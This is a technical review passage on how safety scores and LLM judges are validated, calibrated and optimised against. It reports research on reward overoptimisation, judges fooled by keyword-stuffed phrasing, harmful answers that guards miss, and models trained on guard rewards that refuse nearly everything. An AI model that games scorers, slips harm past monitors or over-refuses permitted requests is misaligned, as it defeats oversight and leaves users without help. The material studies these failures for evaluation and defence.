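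Prentice, a statistician, had proposed a criterion for valid surrogates in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the whole dependence of the outcome on treatment. Once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction. For a safety score, two versions of a model take the place of drug and placebo, and the condition becomes

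P(Y = 1 | S = s, version) = P(Y = 1 | S = s).

In other words, the link function g has to be the same for both versions.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't establish that a calibration will carry over to a new system. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate strongly correlated with that outcome. Irregular heartbeats may help identify the patients at greatest risk, but that doesn't show how suppressing the irregular beats with a drug would change the risk.

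*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. To check them for a safety score, an evaluator would have to compare the two versions at every score, which takes far more labels than testing whether the errors average out to zero.

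### Testing the average error on each new system

Landesberg and Narayan build their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, around such a test. They first calibrate a cheap judge on a small labelled sample from one system, using isotonic regression. This sorts the outputs by the judge's score and, wherever the reference rating falls as the score rises, replaces the neighbouring ratings with their average. If the reference ratings in order of score are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the calibrated values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The averaging leaves the overall mean unchanged, at 0.45 in this example, so the calibrated values always match the reference ratings on average for the outputs used to fit the calibration.

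A second version of the method also uses the length of each answer, because judges often give higher scores to long answers regardless of quality. It combines the score and the length into one index, ranks the outputs on that index, and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. The calibrated score is f(S, X), where S is the judge's score and X is the additional information, in this case length.

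For each new system, the evaluator labels a small random sample and calculates the residual for each output, which is the label minus the calibrated score. The test is whether

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

The mean residual equals the error in the system's estimated average. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If the mean residual differs significantly from zero, the evaluator should either recalibrate with labels from the new system or not report an average for it.

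The method was tested on five systems, using the 4,961 chatbot prompts mentioned earlier. The calibration came from Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four systems were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" system designed to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge. The reference ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, came from GPT-5 rather than people.

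The calibration passed the test for three of the four new systems and failed for the unhelpful one, where the mean residual was −0.31. A high rating here means a good answer, so the calibrated scores made the system look much better than GPT-5 judged it to be. The equivalent mistake with a safety score would be to underestimate harm.

A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect. Even if the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.45, which is typical of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about a quarter of the time, a test at the 5% level would detect the shift 80% of the time with fewer than 20 labels. A smaller shift takes many more labels to detect. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to short programming problems, automated tests checked whether the code worked, and the mean residual was −0.065. With the same standard deviation, detecting that shift 80% of the time would take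 about 375 labels, well above the recommended range.

The raw judge scores ranked 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly, but their confidence intervals contained the reference average in none of 50 runs. Calibrating the scores but treating the fitted curve as exact gave 95% intervals that contained the reference average only 15% to 52% of the time.

To fix this, Landesberg and Narayan add the mean residual of the labelled outputs to the average calibrated score, much as in prediction-powered inference. They calculate each output's residual from a curve fitted without that output's group, then repeat the procedure on 2,000 resamples of the data, refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals contained the reference average about 95% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan left the unhelpful system out of all these coverage figures.

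A calibration that passes the test may still have a nonzero mean residual that the sample was too small to detect. An evaluator who needs an upper bound on a failure rate should therefore add the upper confidence limit of the mean residual to the estimate. With 200 labels and a failure rate of about 4%, the residuals could have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which puts the one-sided 95% limit 2.3 percentage points above the observed mean. A failure rate estimated at 4% would then have an upper bound above 6%, even if the observed mean residual were exactly zero.

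### Errors that cancel in the average

As Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge, a calibration can pass this test and still be wrong for subgroups or in the tails. Suppose that a calibrated score predicts a 1% failure rate for every output. In fact, 5.5% of answers to medical questions are harmful, as are 0.5% of all other answers, and one question in ten is medical. The failure rate is

0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%,

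so the mean residual is zero and the calibration passes, although it understates the risk of medical answers by a factor of 5.5. If medical questions later make up a fifth of the traffic, the failure rate rises to 1.5% and the estimate stays at 1%.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest looking for such errors by testing subgroups separately, or by dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. Testing each of ten groups as precisely as the original test takes about ten times as many labels. Both methods also find only errors that line up with the chosen groups. For example, dividing the outputs by score wouldn't reveal the problem with medical answers if they receive the same scores as other answers.

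Landesberg and Narayan also measured how much a change in the base rate can bias a calibration, using 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. One answer in each pair, A, won 51% of the time in the test data. When A won only 30% of the time in the calibration sample, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it won 70% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too high. A correction based on the judge's error rates had an average bias below 0.007, although its intervals were wider when the two samples matched.

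Scores outside the labelled range cause a different problem. Isotonic regression has no data there, so it extends the curve as a flat line. If the highest score in the labelled sample was 0.6 and 20% of outputs at that score were harmful, the curve also gives 20% at 0.9, where the true probability might be 80%. Landesberg and Narayan treat a calibration as suspect when more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside the labelled range, and they withhold the system's average until someone labels outputs with those scores. But a 5% limit is much too high for rare failures. If 1% of outputs scored 0.9 in this example, this error alone would understate the failure rate by 0.6 percentage points.

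### From agreement on outputs to changes in outcomes

Developers often use scores to decide whether a change to a system is an improvement. Schultzberg (2026), writing at the music-streaming company Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the usual evidence for a score doesn't justify this use. The judge that assigns the scores may agree with people about individual outputs, but the developer needs to know whether a change in the average score predicts a change in the outcome. Developers normally measure the outcome with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

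Schultzberg distinguishes four claims about the validity of a score.

| Claim | What the evidence compares | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level validity | Individual outputs | A judge agrees with human labels |
| Cross-system validity | Different models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level surrogacy | Users within one experiment | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
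| Trial-level surrogacy | Changes to a system | Past changes in score matched with changes in outcome |

Validation studies usually support output-level or cross-system validity, but a decision to release a new version on its scores alone requires trial-level surrogacy. This means that effects on the score predict effects on the outcome across a class of similar changes. The concept comes from medical statistics, as does unit-level surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition.

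Schultzberg proves with two constructed examples that neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. In one, every change raises the average score by either 1 or 2 points and moves the average outcome by either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Within each experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the score. If the score rises by 2 and the outcome falls by 1, each added point lowers the average outcome by 0.5. Prentice's condition holds in every experiment, but the size of the rise in the score does not help predict whether the outcome will improve, because the effect of each point on the outcome differs between experiments.

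In the other example, each change shifts the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, while the random variation in the two is unrelated. A developer could predict a change's effect on the outcome perfectly from its effect on the score. Prentice's condition still fails because a single user's score is a noisy indication of which version the user had, so knowing the version helps predict the outcome even given the score.

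### When measured harm falls and real harm rises

A judge can get the direction of a change wrong if it is less accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose that 2% of the old version's outputs are harmful and that the judge detects 90% of them. The new version produces harmful outputs 3% of the time, but in a style that the judge recognises less well, so it detects only 50%. With no false alarms, the measured rates are

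0.9 × 2% = 1.8% for the old version, and 0.5 × 3% = 1.5% for the new one.

Between the two versions, measured harm falls by a sixth while real harm rises by half. This is a case of the surrogate paradox, because validating the judge on either version alone would show a close relationship between its verdicts and harm. In both versions, all the outputs it flags are harmful and nearly all the others are harmless.

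Schultzberg shows that a much smaller difference in accuracy can have the same effect when the event is common. In an example about a customer-support agent, the judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones from the old version. The new version raises the true share of good replies by 2 points to 65%, but the judge recognises only 87% of its good replies, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Scoring more replies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, a measured fall of 0.25 points is compatible with anything from a true fall of 3.8 points to a true rise of 3.2.

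When harm is rare, small differences in the false-positive rate are the greater danger, because they apply to nearly all outputs. Suppose the share of harmful outputs doubles from 0.1% in the old version to 0.2% in the new one, and the judge detects 90% of them in both. If the judge wrongly flags 1.0% of the old version's harmless outputs and 0.9% of the new version's, the total share flagged falls slightly, from 1.089% to 1.078%, even though harm has doubled.

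Finding such differences requires labelling outputs from both versions and estimating the judge's error rates for each version. This takes many labels when harm is rare, because recall depends only on harmful outputs. At a failure rate of 2%, 1,000 labelled outputs contain about 20 harmful ones, enough to distinguish a recall of 0.9 from 0.5 but not from 0.8.

### What past changes can teach

Schultzberg's method needs a record of many earlier changes for which the developer measured the effect on both score and outcome, because a single change isn't enough to establish a relationship between the two. It also assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper.

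Sampling noise makes the relationship in such a record look weaker than it is. In the support-agent example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise in measuring them has a variance of 1, so 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variance is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, so the share is 0.5. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the observed squared correlation will be about

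0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who saw a correlation of 0.24 might discard a useful score. Schultzberg corrects the figure by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating the correlation. The correction assumes that the errors in score and outcome are unrelated, which may be false if both come from the same conversations. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86, although the true value was 0.6.

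The attenuation would be severe when failures are rare. Suppose failure rates are around 0.1%, the true change between versions has a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, and people label 10,000 outputs from each version. The noise in each measured change then has a standard deviation of about 0.045 points, so only 17% of the observed variance comes from true changes. A true squared correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.1, even if the scores had no measurement error. Correcting for the attenuation would still leave an imprecise estimate. When Schultzberg simulated 200 past changes with noise variances twice as large as the true ones and a true squared correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate had a typical error of 0.28.

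The choice of past changes also matters, because pooling different kinds of change can create a relationship between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any of them. In one of Schultzberg's examples, one kind of change lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on score and outcome are unrelated, but the squared correlation across both kinds together is 0.81. Validating a benchmark across very different models has the same weakness. The score may separate a weak model from a strong one but fail to predict whether a small change to the strong one makes it better or worse.

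A record can also be misleading if developers ran A/B tests only for changes that had already passed a check on the score. The scores in such a record cover a narrow range, so the correction may subtract more noise than there is variation left. In one such case, the corrected squared correlation is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

Given a reliable record, Schultzberg derives a rule with two cut-offs, assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution. The developer releases a change if its score improves enough that the outcome has at most a 10% chance of not improving. The developer drops it if the score falls enough that the outcome has at most a 10% chance of improving, and runs an A/B test in all other cases. In the support-agent example, with a squared correlation of 0.6, the developer releases changes that improve the score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by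 at least 3.02. About 20% of changes then need no A/B test, compared with only 3% at a squared correlation of 0.3.

Schultzberg's one application to real data uses headline experiments from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected squared correlation between the change in rating and the change in click rate was 0.023. Noise can't explain much of this weak correlation, since about 93% of the variance in the rating changes and 74% of the variance in the click-rate changes was real. The cut-off for release was an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test under the rule.

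This result is weak evidence about judges in general, because a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. Schultzberg chose the mismatch between clarity and clicks partly to show that a precisely measured score can still fail to predict an outcome. The data also included ten kinds of headline change with 9 to 27 examples of each, too few to establish whether the rating worked for any particular kind.

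### Drift after decisions depend on the score

Once a developer releases some changes on their scores alone, new outcome measurements come only from changes with middling scores, which still go to an A/B test. Schultzberg proves that these measurements are compatible with any rate of harmful releases, from 0% to 100%, among the changes that skip the test. A safety team that reads only flagged outputs has the same problem, because it can find false alarms but not harmful outputs that went unflagged.

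Schultzberg simulated a break in the relationship between score and outcome to see how long it would go unnoticed. From the seventh period on, changes that raised the true score by more than 2 points brought smaller and smaller improvements in the outcome, and eventually harm. The rule still released about 19 of 150 proposed changes per period, but 31% of the releases failed to improve the outcome, compared with a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

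The remedy is to measure the outcome for a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip the test. When 40% of releases received such an audit, the monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, a median of 3.5 periods after it began. The selection must be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious cases will mostly pick those the score already marks as doubtful. In a safety evaluation, people would similarly label random outputs from versions that passed on their scores, including outputs that scored close to zero.

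Landesberg and Narayan likewise recommend repeating their residual test on fresh labels over time, but each repetition can raise a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. When they compared four new systems, they divided the 5% among the tests, which makes each test stricter but also less likely to detect a real shift.

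### The size of an audit for rare failures

Neither study measured harmful outputs. Landesberg and Narayan studied the quality of chatbot answers, preferences between answers and the correctness of code, while Schultzberg used headline clicks and simulations. Their reasoning also applies to harm, but an audit of 50 to 200 labels is far too small when failures are rare.

Suppose earlier labels established that 0.1% of the old version's outputs were harmful, and the new version's rate is 0.2%. A random sample of 200 outputs from the new version would contain no harmful ones 67% of the time, compared with 82% for the old version. Even if the rate had risen tenfold to 1%, 13% of such samples would contain none.

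A residual test on those samples could mislead for the same reason as the normal approximation in the toxicity method. If the calibrated score is about 0.001 for every output and no output is labeled harmful, every residual is about −0.001. A standard formula would then give a tiny margin of error and make the calibration appear to overstate harm.

The number of harmful outputs in an audit approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so an evaluator can use it to calculate how many outputs to audit. The audit should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the rate is still 0.1%, and detect the higher rate at least 80% of the time. The table gives audit sizes that meet both requirements and assumes two minutes of reading per output.

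| New failure rate | Outputs to label | Harmful outputs that trigger an alarm | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 or more | 10 hours |
| 0.2% | 9,100 | 15 or more | 303 hours |
| 0.15% | 31,000 | 41 or more | 1,033 hours |

These figures hold if the old rate of 0.1% is known. If it also has to be estimated from a sample, detecting a doubling takes about 18,500 labels from each version.

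Scores can reduce the number of labels needed if the additional harmful outputs score high. The evaluator can label a larger share of high-scoring outputs and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But if the additional harmful outputs score close to zero, like the dangerous instructions in bland prose described earlier, the evaluator still needs about 9,100 labels from low-scoring outputs.

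Spreading the audit over time delays detection of a rise in the harmful-output rate. If a team labels 100 random outputs a day, it takes 91 days to reach 9,100. By then, a system that answers a million queries a day would have produced about 91,000 more harmful outputs than at the old rate.

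## Training a model against the score that measures it

Developers often use a safety score to change a system as well as to measure it. They may drop high-scoring documents from the training data, reward a model for low-scoring answers, or generate several answers and keep the one with the lowest score. Each method applies optimisation pressure towards low scores, which favours harmless outputs but also harmful ones that the scorer misses. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

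### Lowering toxicity as Perspective API measures it

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw trained on labelled online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion.

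They tried three interventions, alone and in combination:

- Training-data filtering removes web documents that Perspective API scores above a limit, and then trains a model on the rest. At the strictest limit, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.
- Output filtering generates up to four continuations of a prompt and returns the first that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. A separate classifier provided these scores, so that Perspective API wouldn't both filter and evaluate the text.
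- Steering, with a method called PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, towards text that a small added classifier considers non-toxic.

For the automatic evaluation, each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
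|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| Training-data filtering (0.05) | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtering | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% |

If all non-toxic prompts carry the same risk, a rate of 1% over 25 attempts means about one continuation in 2,500 scores above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions in such low scores would be meaningful, so they collected human ratings.

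The researchers prepared 300 continuations from each model, and at least three people judged whether each one added to the toxicity of the prompt. The raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure" ratings, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. A random sample would have contained very few continuations with high scores, so they included more of these and weighted the results to correct for it.

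The human ratings confirmed that the interventions had reduced toxicity, and models with lower average scores generally had lower average human ratings too. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. For example, two continuations from a model with both filters, a description of a beer and an advertisement for double bass lessons, scored 0.90 and 0.95.

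### Why the remaining high scores are mostly errors

Suppose a toxicity classifier scores 10,000 outputs, and 500 toxic and 50 harmless ones score above 0.75. An intervention removes 98% of those toxic outputs but has little effect on the harmless ones, which score high because of an unusual word or topic. That leaves 10 toxic and 50 harmless outputs above 0.75. The share of high-scoring outputs that are toxic falls from 91% to 17%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

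This happens partly because precision falls as the base rate falls. The intervention also matters, because a filter that uses a different classifier leaves in place the false alarms that only Perspective API raises. In the example, removing the last ten toxic outputs would lower the number of high scores by only a sixth, and a developer would have to remove harmless text to lower it further.

Words for identity groups caused many of the errors. In the original model, 4.1% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all continuations. After the strictest training-data filtering, the share among high-scoring continuations rose to 30.2%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and considered 32% false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

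### Lost coverage of groups and dialects

Removing text that the classifier wrongly considers toxic also makes a model worse at producing such text. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, the average of −ln(probability) that the model gives to each token of an existing text. A higher loss means worse prediction. Filtering the training data raised the loss on all the text they tested, and the most strictly filtered model predicted web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

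The increase in loss was larger for text about marginalised groups. The loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost the same before filtering (3.414 and 3.412), but higher for female actors afterwards. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups in the original model but the largest increase after filtering.

Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective API scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. The original model already predicted the African-American tweets less well, and filtering widened the difference. When the researchers used tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective API flagged continuations as toxic for 22% of African-American prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Human raters found similarly little toxicity in both, with averages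 of 0.02 and 0.04, though each average came from only 100 continuations.

A small increase in loss is also no evidence that a model can still write about a group. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per token on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε) / n. A filter that accepted each text about female actors with a probability of only one in 100 million would therefore add at most 0.18 per token to the loss on a 100-token text.

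### What the ratings show about missed toxicity

All these errors are false alarms, so they loosen an upper bound on toxicity without making it false. The study provides much less evidence about toxic text with low scores. The average human ratings include such text, so they would probably have risen if a lot of toxicity had shifted into low-scoring outputs. But Welbl and colleagues don't report how often raters found toxicity at low scores after the interventions.

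Their sample was also too small to establish a low miss rate. About 105 of the 300 continuations per model came from the lowest quarter of the scale. Even if none had been toxic, they would support only an upper bound of 2.8% on the miss rate. That bound is about 70 times the rate at which continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5 after both filters, which was one in 2,500. Most of the remaining toxicity could therefore have been in text with low Perspective API scores.

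### When more optimisation makes results worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a score before performance on the true objective gets worse. They studied reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, so higher scores are better here. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the proxies.

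They did this in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give that answer than the starting model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score follows

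R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain d − 0.25d² is greatest where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero, so the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, which requires

ln n + 1/n = 5, so n is about 147.

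The table shows how the gain changes with n.

| Answers generated (n) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula for best-of-n selection using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which would be about 20 with the same coefficients. But the two peaks aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

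Part of the shortfall comes from ordinary noise. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves, then selecting for a high score raises the true value by only

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

of the increase in the score. With noise a third as variable as the true value, a 4-point rise in the score brings a true gain of 3 points. But noise of this kind can't make the true value fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers are better may continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

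Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Both papers concern general answer quality and use a model in place of human judgement.

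### Errors with heavy tails

Developers commonly penalise KL divergence during training to keep the model close to outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the scorer's error. X is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

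To see why, suppose that large errors push scores above t with probability 1/t³. A model could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers that score above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. Answers above 1,000 score 1,500 on average, so the average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only about

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) = 0.16.

If the model instead gives answers that score above 100,000 once in 10,000 cases, the average score still rises by about 10, but the KL divergence drops to about 0.0025. Nearly all of the model's answers are unchanged, and the few extreme ones score high only because of error. With a light tail, where scores exceed t with probability e^(−t), giving answers above 1,000 in 1% of cases would also raise the average by about 10, but the KL divergence would be nearly 10. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore prevent it.

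The same problem affects selecting answers by score. If the score's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, answers with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones.

Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty can raise the true value, V, without limit if V has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of V. Without independence, this result can fail. Suppose that V follows a standard normal distribution and that the scorer makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1. If those errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, extremely high scores come almost entirely from large errors on middling answers, so selecting for them can't raise the average of V above about 1.

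When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found none that a model could exploit at low KL divergence. Light tails, with errors independent of the true value, should have prevented the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

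Scores with a fixed maximum, such as guard-model probabilities and judge ratings, can't produce the extreme case. Refusal log-odds have no such maximum. But even a bounded score can reward undetected harm. If a guard scores both refusals and ciphered harmful instructions at 0.01, training against that score doesn't favor refusals.

### Guard models as rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a guard model, Qwen3Guard, with two rewards. The first was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The second combined the guard's verdict with a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The developers used two other models to judge the results, to avoid evaluating with the guard they had trained against. The table gives results for answers generated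 without reasoning.

| Model | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Guard and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Trained on the guard reward alone, the model became safe by refusing nearly everything. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports the same result for a small model trained only on guard feedback, although this reward worked best for the study's mid-sized models.

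The combined reward avoided most refusals, but the two judges gave different estimates of how safe the model was. Before training, Qwen3-235B labeled 1.5 times as many answers unsafe as WildGuard did. After training, it labeled seven times as many unsafe (13.5% compared with 1.9%). Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter standard to borderline answers, or the remaining harm may be of a kind that guard models tend to miss. Human labels would be needed to tell which explanation is correct.

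### Missed harm during training

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured missed harm directly in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Jev, the model that assigns probabilities to alignment failures. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. They used Qwen3Guard, which played no part in the reward, to classify answers as harmful, and tracked the harmful answers to which Jev gave a probability of harm of 0.07 or less. These answers, as a share of all answers to harmful prompts, are the second term of the two-term bound, m(τ) × P(S ≤ τ), with τ at 0.07.

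In the main Llama run, this missed harm fell from 1.48% of answers to 0.54%. It fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But in most of these runs, missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training reduced the harm that Jev detected by a larger proportion than the harm it missed. For example, if total harm in the main run had fallen from 10% of answers to 2%, the missed share would have risen from 15% to 27%.

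By contrast, when Lee, Moon and colleagues rounded the same probabilities to a reward of 0 or 1, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. An evaluator who reused the miss rate from before training would have reported a bound that was too low. The increase did not show up on the usual benchmark, HarmBench, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

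A rounded reward doesn't train the model to lower a probability of harm from 0.4 to 0.01, since both earn a 1. It also makes training signals rarer and larger. All eight answers to a harmful prompt received the same rounded reward in 92% of cases, compared with 70% to 75% for the unrounded reward, and the model learned nothing from those answers. The researchers haven't shown that this caused the rise. The rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and scores from a second held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant change on those prompts.

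The two held-out judges also gave different results when WildGuard supplied the reward. Missed harm stayed flat in both runs according to Qwen3Guard, but rose in both according to gpt-oss-120b, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the answers that accounted for this rise began with a refusal and then provided what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe.

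### Held-out scorers

A scorer not used in training can reveal when a model has learned to raise only the score it was trained on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an example from outside safety, in which an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of keywords the judge scored highly. This raised the score without improving the content. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the training run with the highest reward, 0.855, improved least on the held-out test. That run also used 1,000 training prompts while the other two used 30, so the comparison is only suggestive.

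Held-out scorers can also check for excessive caution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate judge that counts needless refusals and safe-looking but unhelpful answers as exploitation of the reward.

A second scorer reduces missed harm only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30. It missed 10.9% of the 267 overall, so it would have missed only about three of the 30 if its errors had been independent of Jev's. Together, the two scorers would have missed 5.6% of the harmful answers, compared with 1.2% if their errors had been independent.

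Stronger judges didn't solve this problem. After training the model, Lee, Moon and colleagues had two people label 200 answers. Jev had confidently passed ten of the answers that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of those ten.

A scorer also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between models. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the best held-out score, they are doing best-of-n selection on the versions, and the released version's score will tend to be too favourable.

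### Limits on optimisation

Stopping early loses little when most of the benefit comes first. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of ten answers achieves 83% of the greatest possible gain. But a developer can't locate the peak from the proxy score, because that score keeps rising past it.

A KL penalty is a less reliable limit. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the proxy became more misleading. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty would be useless if the proxy's errors were heavy-tailed.

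Even light optimisation can make high scores unreliable. Welbl and colleagues used an output filter that chose among at most four continuations, which limits the KL divergence from the unfiltered model to ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.64. Yet the filter cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a high-scoring continuation from 44% to 5%. A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent false alarms from dominating the high scores, because this can happen once most of the clearly toxic continuations are gone.

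### Fresh labels after training

Developers can also collect new labels on the trained model's outputs and retrain the scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate the benefit of dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the true gain increases by β × d × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 5.0 to about 12. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if rounds become too short. New labels also don't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

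More labels bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of labels is the limiting factor, doubling performance would require raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

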